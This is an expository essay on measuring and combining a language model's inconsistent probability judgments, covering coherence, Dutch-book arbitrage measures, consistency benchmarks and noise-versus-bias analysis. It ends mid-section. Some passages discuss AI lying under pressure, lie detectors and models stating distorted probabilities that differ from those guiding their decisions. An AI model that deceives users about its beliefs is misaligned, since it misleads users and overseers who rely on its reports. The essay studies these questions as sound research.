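# Combining a language model's inconsistent probabilities into one belief

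## The problem: one model, one event, several probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment ("token") in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train such networks further to make chat assistants, which people now ask about uncertain matters, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or how an experiment will turn out. The assistant can answer with a probability, but that probability may change if the user rewords the question, presents it as a bet, or tells the assistant to answer as a cautious expert, even though the event and the evidence are the same. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that presenting a decision as a bet instead of a set of error costs hardly affected the strongest models they tested but affected weaker ones considerably. When answers do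 vary, it is unclear whether they reflect a single probability that deserves to be called the model's belief, and whether combining them would recover it.

### Credence and coherence

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 percent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A credence differs from a belief about chances. In an example from *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), believing with 99 percent credence that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99 percent chance that Paris is in France. This difference is easy to miss with language models because people usually ask for a model's credence by asking how probable something is.

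Credences in related propositions constrain each other. For a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* requires that each credence be at least zero, that the credences sum to 1, and that the credence in any proposition equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. For example, regulators might approve a drug by the end of the year, and pharmacies might stock it by then. Exactly one of "approved" and "not approved" is true, so the two credences must sum to 1. "Approved and in pharmacies" holds in only some of the possibilities where "approved" holds, so it cannot have the higher credence. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them.

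A common argument for coherence is that incoherent credences expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hofweber and colleagues instead use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Each credence's error is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, and the total error is the sum of these. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower total error however the world turns out. This argument applies only to something that aims at truth. They therefore hold that coherence is a fair demand on a model whose further training rewarded truthfulness, but not on one that has only learned to continue text from the internet, since that text contradicts itself.

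### An invented case

The case below and its numbers are invented for illustration. A user gives a model a file of evidence on a drug under review and asks, in four separate conversations, whether the drug will be approved by the end of the year.

| How the user puts the question | Answer | Implied probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly: what is the chance of approval? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| What is the chance of non-approval? | 0.55 | 0.45 |
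| Chance of approval, answering as a skeptical reviewer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of approval, answering as an enthusiastic investor | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The answers 0.60 for approval and 0.55 for non-approval sum to 1.15, so they cannot both come from one probability distribution. Joyce's argument applies to them directly. Replacing them with 0.525 and 0.475 lowers the total squared error from 0.463 to 0.451 if regulators approve the drug, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if they do not.

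The reviewer's and the investor's answers raise a different difficulty. Giving the same event probabilities of 0.30 and 0.80 is incoherent if a single believer gave both, but two characters who gave them may simply disagree, as two people reading the same file might, without either making a mistake in probability. Which description fits depends on what we take the believer to be. In the strict sense, a model is its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, together with the network design that uses them. An instance is those weights together with the text of one conversation. A persona is a character or role that a model takes on because of its prompt or training. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss candidates of all three kinds for the owner of a language model's mental states, if it has any.

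The plain question also involves a persona. According to *the persona selection model*, an essay on how assistants come to behave as they do, the later stages of training refine one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On that view, 0.60 is the Assistant's answer, and we would need an argument to show that it represents the model as a whole any better than the reviewer's 0.30 does. A model-level belief would be a single credence that belongs to the model itself, not to one of its answers, conversations or personas.

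The plain average of the four implied probabilities is about 0.54. Any list of answers has an average, even answers from four strangers, so the existence of an average is no evidence that anyone believes it.

### Getting a probability out of a model

All four numbers in the table are verbalized probabilities, which the model writes in its reply. This is the simplest method, and it works with any chat assistant. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can yield 0.60 one time and 0.65 the next. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) partly addresses this by asking the question five times in a separate context that mentions no decision or payoff, then averaging the replies, but averaging does not remove a bias that all five replies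 share. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that further training may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

Someone with access to the token probabilities can skip the written number. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probability of the model's assenting with that of its dissenting:

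credence in p = A / (A + D)

Here A is the total probability of all affirmative replies ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and D is the total probability of all negative ones. If affirmative replies have a probability of 0.54, negative ones 0.36 and evasions the remaining 0.10, the formula gives 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. Dividing by A + D keeps evasive or irrelevant replies from lowering the credence.

Keeling and Street consider much the same formula and reject it, partly because it discards replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Nobody has a principled way to merge a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such replies out so that they can test whether a model's hedging matches its credence, which would be circular if the hedging had helped to fix the credence. Keeling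 and Street's other objection is harder to answer. The token probabilities change when the user rewords the question without changing its meaning, and the formula relies on one arbitrarily chosen wording.

Such shifts can be large. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and held each answer fixed while changing the text in front of it. Each answer's score was the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence estimate. The order of the answers changed too. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so rescaling the scores would not undo the effect. These scores measure confidence in a written answer, so the figures may not carry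 over to the yes/no ratio above, but they are evidence against treating a token probability as a direct reading of something fixed inside the model. There is also a practical limit, since most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026).

Repeated sampling needs no such access. The user asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials would have a credence of about 0.95 that Fincher directed it. But the count depends on settings that the user controls. The main one is temperature, a number that divides each token's raw score before the scores are converted into probabilities. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies and have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1. The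 probability of "yes" rises to about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.55 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street accept that temperature 1, the usual value in training, is a non-arbitrary choice if one also samples from the full range of tokens. But they see no reason to think that the frequency tracks a credence at all. Their doubt is reasonable, because a forecaster who always names the more likely outcome would answer "yes" every time, whether their credence was 0.60 or 0.99. For one-word replies, the method is also not independent of the token probabilities, since the frequencies converge on them over many trials.

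The bets a model accepts can also indicate how probable it considers an event. Suppose a bet gains r points if regulators approve the drug and loses one point if they do not. Smolin and Wilder explain that someone who cares only about the expected number of points accepts when their credence exceeds 1/(r + 1). This threshold is 0.50 at r = 1 and about 0.67 at r = 0.5, so a model that accepts the bet at r = 1 but refuses it at r = 0.5 is acting like someone with a credence between 0.50 and 0.67.

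Inferring a probability from a bet requires an assumption about what the bettor wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who so dislikes the anxiety of betting that they turn down good bets on things they are sure of. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60 percent and refuses a bet on it at 2:1. Its credence may really be below one third, or it may be averse to betting; the weaker models in their experiments often needed a higher probability before acting when the action was a bet. Experimenters can try to separate these explanations by disguising the choice, for instance as an insurance purchase or a contract with the same threshold, as in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. With human subjects, economists usually assume that people prefer more money to less and pay them accordingly. Yamin and colleagues think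 such an assumption is hard to justify for a model, which an experimenter cannot credibly pay. Asking a person for a probability may also influence what they choose afterwards, but an experimenter can avoid this problem with a model by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

### The best forecast and the model's belief

Which number best predicts whether regulators will approve the drug is a separate question from which number, if any, the model believes. If regulators approve the drug, 0.80 was the closest of the four answers, and a long run of similar cases would show which way of asking, or which mixture of answers, predicts best. That would not make 0.80 the model's belief. An analyst who knew that regulators approve nine in ten drugs at this stage (again an invented figure) could forecast 0.90 without consulting the model. That forecast might well be more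 accurate, but it would tell the analyst nothing about what the model believes.

Yamin and colleagues observe that a decision maker may sincerely hold inaccurate beliefs, and that a model may state probabilities that differ from the ones guiding its decisions. Keeling and Street likewise distinguish measuring a model's credence from eliciting a calibrated number. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the things given 80 percent turn out true. Keeling and Street note, following earlier work by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, that a model might achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person.

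An investor deciding whether to buy shares in the drug's maker needs only a good forecast, but someone who has to explain or correct a model's behavior needs to know what the model believes. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and the developer would need a different remedy in each case.

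This problem matters most for accusations of lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) instructs an automated judge to count a statement as a lie if the assistant believes it is false when making it. Under this definition, a sincere mistake is not a lie and a true statement can be one, so checking an answer against the facts doesn't settle whether the model lied. Whether an answer is honest also depends on what the user asked for. If someone with a credence of 0.60 says "It will be approved", the reply is honest if the user asked for a best guess, but misleading if the user wanted to know how sure the speaker was. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates these requests and notes that each needs its own definition of honesty.

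Any such definition needs a belief to compare the statement with, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that their formula does not supply one. The formula captures only the belief revealed by a model's replies, so it fails for a model that can answer contrary to what it believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares statements with the stance that the default assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A statement that contradicts this stance counts as a lie even if it suits the role the model is playing, because the user receives the same false content either way. By this standard, the reviewer in the drug case who calls approval unlikely would be lying if the Assistant consistently thinks it likely.

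But the Assistant may have no consistent view. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, asks about each proposition three times in neutral terms and, for yes/no propositions, adds two indirect questions as a check. When the replies conflict, it records that the model has "no belief" and does not count the model's statement under pressure as a lie. In the drug case, the model's answers to the two neutral questions conflict. Its answer to the plain question gives approval a probability of 0.60, but its answer to the question about non-approval implies a probability of approval of only 0.45. By the benchmark's rule, the model has no belief about the approval, so nothing it says about it, in any role, could be a lie.

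## Measuring inconsistency by guaranteed betting losses

Betting losses can measure how badly a model's answers conflict, which the verdict "no belief" leaves out. Suppose the model has to buy or sell tickets at prices equal to the probabilities it states. In the drug case, a ticket that pays $1 if regulators approve the drug costs $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if they do not costs $0.55. A bettor sells the model both tickets for $1.15. Exactly one of them wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps $0.15, whatever the regulators decide. If the two prices summed to less than $1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

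The same trick works on other incoherent prices. Suppose the model prices "approved" at $0.40 and "approved and in pharmacies" at $0.50. The bettor buys the first ticket and sells the second, gaining $0.10. If the ticket they sold wins, the one they bought also wins and covers the payout, so they always keep at least the $0.10.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that these cases are typical. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states his theorem that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no set of bets priced at those probabilities yields a profit regardless of the outcome. If the prices all come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. The argument below proves the other direction, that any incoherent set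 of prices allows a Dutch book.

The size of the guaranteed profit measures how far a set of answers is from coherence. A tester can compute it without placing any bets or knowing the outcomes, so it is useful for forecasts about distant events.

### Checking linked questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, also aimed to find errors without knowing the right answers, but they did not yet score them by bets. They wrote questions whose answers constrain each other, put them to the model separately, and scored how far the answers broke the constraint. For example, they asked whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and separately whether half or less will be. Other questions were paraphrases of each other, or were about quantities that can only move one way, such as the total number of people who will have climbed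 Mount Everest by different years. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A).

For a question and its negation, the score was the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, which is 0.15 in the drug case. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo committed strong violations on 52.6 percent of the negation pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9 percent. GPT-4 was only slightly better on Bayes' rule, at 58.8 percent against 68.6 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the experimenters told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell to 2.9 percent, but its strong violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

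Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out to fix a drawback of measuring inconsistency by a simple distance. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation add up to 0.10 more than 1, and probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less, so a simple distance gives both pairs the same score. Yet in the second pair, the first answer implies a probability of 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the 0.01 given directly. There was also no common unit for adding up violations of different checks.

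Their solution was to score every check by the profit a trader could guarantee in a particular kind of market, one that pays traders for moving prices. A trader who moves an event's price from F to p earns log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not. For an event A and its negation ¬A, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(F(A)(1−F(¬A))) + √((1−F(A))F(¬A)))

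where F(A) and F(¬A) are the model's two answers and the logarithm is the natural one. To see where this comes from, let the trader move the prices to p and 1 − p. If A happens, the trader earns 2 log p − log(F(A)(1−F(¬A))). If it does not, they earn 2 log(1−p) − log((1−F(A))F(¬A)). Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal, and solving for that point gives V.

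With answers of 0.6 and 0.5, the two square roots are √0.30 ≈ 0.548 and √0.20 ≈ 0.447. They sum to about 0.995, so V is about 0.01. For a coherent pair, the sum is exactly 1 and V is zero. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 give a V of about 0.057, more than five times the first pair's. The drug case gives about 0.023, so it fails the check, because Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01.

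They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated more from news articles. They then used a language model to write linked versions, such as by negating a question or joining two related ones with "and", and used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended logical form. There were ten kinds of check, and the forecasters answered each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the sets built from forecasting-site questions.

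All these questions had known outcomes, so Paleka and colleagues could also test whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

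| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy closely on both sets of questions. The negation check did so on only one set, and on the other, forecasters that violated it more tended to be slightly more accurate. These results come from about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024 and may not hold for later ones. Part of the correlation reflects general ability. The forecasters' error rates on a standard multiple-choice exam that doesn't test forecasting correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks. When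 Paleka and colleagues repaired a forecaster's answers to pass a chosen check, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

### The largest profit against a whole set of answers

Checks on small groups of questions can miss a conflict that involves more of them. If a model gives each of three mutually exclusive outcomes a probability of 0.40, any two of these are compatible, but all three sum to 1.20. Andrews and Sarkar therefore look for the best bet against all the answers at once. They number the events i and the possible outcomes j, and write pᵢ for the model's probability of event i. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i holds in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it:

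arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, the minimum takes the outcome where that profit is lowest, and the maximum chooses the stakes that make this lowest profit as large as possible. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. Finding these stakes is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve exactly. In the drug case, the bettor stakes half a unit against each answer and makes a profit of 0.075 per unit staked.

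That figure is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set. The coherent replacements given earlier, 0.525 and 0.475, each differ from the answers by 0.075. The equality holds for any set of answers. Suppose an opponent picks the outcome that is worst for the bettor. The bettor's guaranteed profit is the same if the opponent picks a probability distribution over outcomes instead, since an average can't be lower than its lowest member. By a standard minimax theorem, it is also the same if the opponent chooses first. The bettor then does best by staking everything on the event where the stated probability differs most from the distribution's. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible, and its probabilities are the nearest coherent set. If the answers are incoherent, some difference always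 remains, so the bettor has a guaranteed profit, which is the second half of de Finetti's theorem. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives much the same proof and traces the equality to work published in 2002.

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts of stock returns. They showed a model a stock's returns on the previous 60 days and asked about the next day's return, z, measured in standard deviations. Cutting the scale at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. In one especially incoherent case, it put the chance of a z between −1 and 0 at 0.4000 and of a z between 0 and 1 at 0.3833. These sum to 0.7833, but the model put the chance of a z between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range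 and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes a third of the difference, about 0.011, whatever the return is.

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that had seemed especially coherent in earlier trials. Its average arbitrage profit over 100 combinations of stock and day was 0.002, which is small but about forty times the most that rounding could have produced. Fourteen other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the same basic questions. Average profits varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Given the link between profit and distance, a profit of 0.199 means that every coherent set of probabilities differs from at least one of the model's answers by at least 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91,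 so here too the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Probabilities were more inconsistent when the questions had closer logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, the bettor's average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, and the bettor still made more from the sets with closer logical connections.

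The experimenters also inserted short notes from the supposed user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence significantly, and irrelevant context could increase it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a user who felt "really optimistic" and from one who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. A model that shifts every answer toward 70 percent would produce this result, because it would overprice both an event and its complement. Evidence should move the 14 answers together, from one coherent set to another, so the added incoherence would be an error even if a user's optimism were weak evidence about the stock.

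Some relevant information had the same effect. Naming the company increased the average profit, and adding a news headline or instructions for a forecasting procedure increased it a good deal. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced it.

Asking about all 14 events in a single query almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would cause. Andrews and Sarkar take this as a sign that models may be able to forecast more coherently when induced to reason across related events. The result is ambiguous about what the model believes, because coherent answers to the full list could arise in two ways. The model may have one distribution over tomorrow's return, which it reports inaccurately when asked isolated questions. Or it may have no such distribution until it sees the whole list, and then make one up and calculate its answers from it.

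Averaging repeated answers reduced the average profit only modestly. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five repetitions for 95 percent of the questions, so its incoherence was mostly stable and there was little random variation to average away. Averaging can never increase the average profit, because the distance to the coherent set is a convex function, which means the distance of an average is at most the average of the distances.

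### Tests of particular axioms

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a central question for Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) is whether a failed check reflects the model's beliefs or the method of extracting them. Their benchmark, which they call CoherenceBench in a conference abstract, includes two-step questions. For example, to say where the director of *Fight Club* was born, one has to know who directed it and where that person was born. If the question names David Fincher, only the second step remains. Anyone who would get the full question right would also get the shorter one right, so confidence in the answer to the full question should not exceed confidence in the answer to the shorter one.

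Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled replies that agreed. By this measure, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was more confident about the harder question in 31 percent of cases. Its verbalized probabilities were higher for the harder question in only 4.9 percent of cases, but mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1, which left little room for conflict. When the model gave several different answers to one question, its verbalized probabilities for those answers should have summed to 1, but they missed that total by about 5 on average, which amounts to being almost certain of about six incompatible answers.

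Calibration would not reveal such faults. Matta and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if it gives its overall accuracy on them as its confidence in every answer, even though that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

They attribute the 31 percent to the model itself. But by their own account, a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the method measures them inaccurately, or both. They propose attributing a violation to the beliefs when the method gives the same result for differently worded questions. Repeated sampling failed that test, since paraphrases changed the measured confidence by 0.163 on average. The 31 percent may therefore come at least partly from the measurement.

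Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give direct evidence that the measured inconsistency depends on how the probabilities are obtained. They gave models short texts to classify under one of three labels and asked, in separate queries, whether a given label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the probabilities were computed from the first token of the model's reply, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in words. The token probabilities tended to sum to less than 1, and by that measure the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The stated probabilities tended to sum to more than 1. A single fault in the model's beliefs would hardly push two reports of them in opposite directions, so at least some of the incoherence must arise in the reporting.

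The study also covered Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its error was only 0.064, but still about five times what its random variation could explain. Its errors grew with the number of alternatives to add up, and its separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. Asking all ten questions about a text in one request had nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, but it made no difference to Jev's.

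Some recent models do very well on the most familiar axioms of probability. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeated a study in which people judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states in 2020. This time, GPT-5 answered as 553 personas matched to the original participants in age, gender, education and region. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation summed to 1 almost perfectly. It sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more probable than A, but it never rated the combination above both of its parts, as people sometimes do.

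*OptimismBench* (2026) also found that models do worse on harder checks. On its English questions, five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral violated the conjunction rule in 0 to 10 percent of cases. On questions where a larger dose of some cause should shift the probability in a known direction, the same models got the order wrong in 28 to 33 percent of cases. The conjunction fallacy is a textbook example, and Imannezhad and colleagues note that it is unclear whether models that avoid such errors are actually competent at probability or have only learned to avoid particular pitfalls. A model's record on negation and conjunction is therefore weak evidence about its coherence elsewhere.

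### Limits of the measure

A forecaster can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. All this person's probabilities are 0 or 1, but they are coherent, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against them. Uninformative answers can also be coherent. In Li and colleagues' test, a model that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3, regardless of the text, would pass all the checks. Dragonevskiy found something like dogmatism in practice, in a model with 7 billion parameters that had near-zero incoherence and near-total confidence on most questions.

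A low score also covers only the questions the tester asked. No one can ask every question, and the next one may expose a conflict. With n logically independent yes/no propositions there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so 30 propositions give more than a billion. Dragonevskiy cites the result that checking coherence in full is NP-complete, which means that no efficient method is known for large sets. This applies to people as much as to models, so it is unrealistic to say that someone has beliefs only if all their opinions are perfectly coherent.

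The measure's most serious limit here is that it applies to a model's answers, which may or may not correspond to what the model believes, as Andrews and Sarkar stress. In the drug case, a bettor can buy a bet on approval from the skeptical reviewer at 0.30, sell it to the enthusiastic investor at 0.80 and keep 0.50 whatever happens, even if the two characters merely disagree. A guaranteed loss shows a fault in someone's probabilities only if both prices reflect the same believer's views.

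Matta and colleagues hold that probabilities must be consistent even when they are given in separate conversations. A person who estimates the chance of rain in one conversation, and the chance of rain and cold in another, must still follow the conjunction rule and not give the second a higher probability than the first. This is because the person is the same believer in both conversations, but it is disputed whether the same is true of a model.

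A result by Dragonevskiy explains how a model's answers could be inconsistent without any error in prediction. Suppose half the training text is by an author who always asserts a claim and half is by one who always denies it, and each has a recognizable style. A model that predicts this text perfectly will use the style of a question to infer which author is writing. If the style identifies the right author three times in four, the model will give the claim a probability of 0.75 in one style and 0.25 in the other. Its probabilities are coherent within each style, but a bettor who buys at 0.25 in one style and sells at 0.75 in the other makes 0.50. More data or a larger model would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

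Dragonevskiy replies that users choose the style of their questions freely, so when an assistant is in use, the style is no evidence about the claim, and the assistant should give the same answer in both styles. That is a good reason to train assistants differently, but it doesn't show that a single believer made a mistake, because the opinions belong to two different authors.

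## Random variation, biased reports and lasting disagreement

Averaging a model's answers recovers an underlying number only if the answers scatter around that number. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.60 in the drug's approval, and its replies typically differ from their center by 0.10. If the replies center on 0.60 and their errors are independent, the average of 25 replies will typically be off by 0.02. If they center on 0.66, more replies give a more precise estimate of 0.66. If replies to the plain question center on 0.60 while replies to the question about non-approval imply 0.45 for approval, the overall average depends on how often the user asks each question.

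Repeating one question cannot show which of these cases applies, because nobody can observe the model's credence directly. Asking logically related questions can help, because coherent beliefs allow only certain combinations of answers.

### Separating noise from lasting inconsistency

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. By this law, the probability of an event X is the average of its probabilities in each possible situation z, weighted by how probable each situation is:

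P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over all situations z

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call, so no answer could influence another. Other items involved diagnosing a machine fault or judging a chain of claims with invented names. Some gave every probability needed, and others used only words such as "usually".

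The residual, r, is the log-odds of the model's direct answer for X minus the log-odds of the figure implied by its other answers. Near a probability of one half, a residual of 0.1 amounts to about 2.5 percentage points. To find out how much of the residual was noise, Potash put 57 of the items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The analysis treats the residual of item i in wording k as a lasting part μᵢ plus wording noise eᵢₖ:

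rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

σ² = average over items of the variance of rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and rᵢ₃

persistent residual = √(average over items of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ᵢ is an item's mean residual over the three wordings, and the persistent residual counts as zero if the number under the root is negative. The mean of three noisy values still has a third of their noise variance, so without the subtraction an erratic but coherent model would look inconsistent. If every item had residuals of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, their mean would be 0.1 and their variance 0.36. The number under the root would then be 0.01 − 0.12, so the persistent residual would be zero. With residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the persistent residual would be about 0.40.

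The table gives results in log-odds. The mean residual is the average size of the residual over 90 items in their first wording. The other columns cover only the items with three wordings, and the persistent residual gives more weight to large values, so it can exceed the mean residual.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Wording noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
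| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and similar noise, but Potash diagnoses them differently. GLM's residuals scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings would remove most of its inconsistency. Gemini's residuals scatter around nonzero values, which averaging would not remove. The two models' intervals overlap a good deal, so this contrast is only suggestive. The evidence is stronger that Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku each have some lasting inconsistency, since their intervals exclude zero by a clear margin.

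Potash asked each question once per wording, so the wording noise σ combines chance variation between replies with any stable effect of the wording. If "How likely is it" always raises a model's answers, averaging repeated answers to that wording will not remove the effect. Andrews and Sarkar got identical answers to most of their repeated questions, which suggests that chance variation can be small. Averaging over different wordings can cancel stable effects, but the result then depends on which wordings the user includes, and three near-synonyms are a narrow selection.

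For most models, the lasting part of the disagreement varied from item to item, so applying a fixed correction to a model's direct answers would not eliminate it. A lean common to all items accounted for only about 15 percent of Gemini's squared persistent residual. On average, Haiku's direct answers were above the implied figures, while Gemini's were below them. When the three wordings of a question drew different amounts of reasoning, the answers with more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent.

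Larger residuals went with larger errors. Every item had a correct answer, and within each model the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the average error was two to five times as large as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this link is arithmetic, as Potash points out, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A large residual is therefore a reason to distrust an answer, but it does not show which estimate is better. Where Gemini was most inconsistent, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64 percent of the time, compared with only 28 percent for Haiku.

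Sometimes two answers conflict because the model has misread one of the questions. One item gave counts of batteries by production line, charging speed and outcome, and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician charged it slowly regardless of its line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from the line where slow charging worked better. DeepSeek's other answers were all correct and implied the right figure, 0.605. It had answered a question about the batteries that were slowly charged in the data, so the conflict is poor evidence that it had two opinions.

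### Coherent beliefs with biased reports

A model can understand every question and hold coherent beliefs, yet still give persistently inconsistent probabilities if its answers systematically distort those beliefs. Psychologists have developed two precise accounts of such distortion in people.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, call theirs "probability theory plus noise". Someone judges the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones, but misreads each memory with a small probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. If a share p of the remembered days were rainy, the person correctly counts p(1 − d) and wrongly adds (1 − p)d, so the average report is

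(1 − 2d)p + d

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the average report is 0.82, no matter how many times one asks. The misreadings are random, but they do not cancel out. Rainy days outnumber dry ones nine to one, so more of them are misread. With the same d, a p of 0.1 gives an average report of 0.18, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.5.

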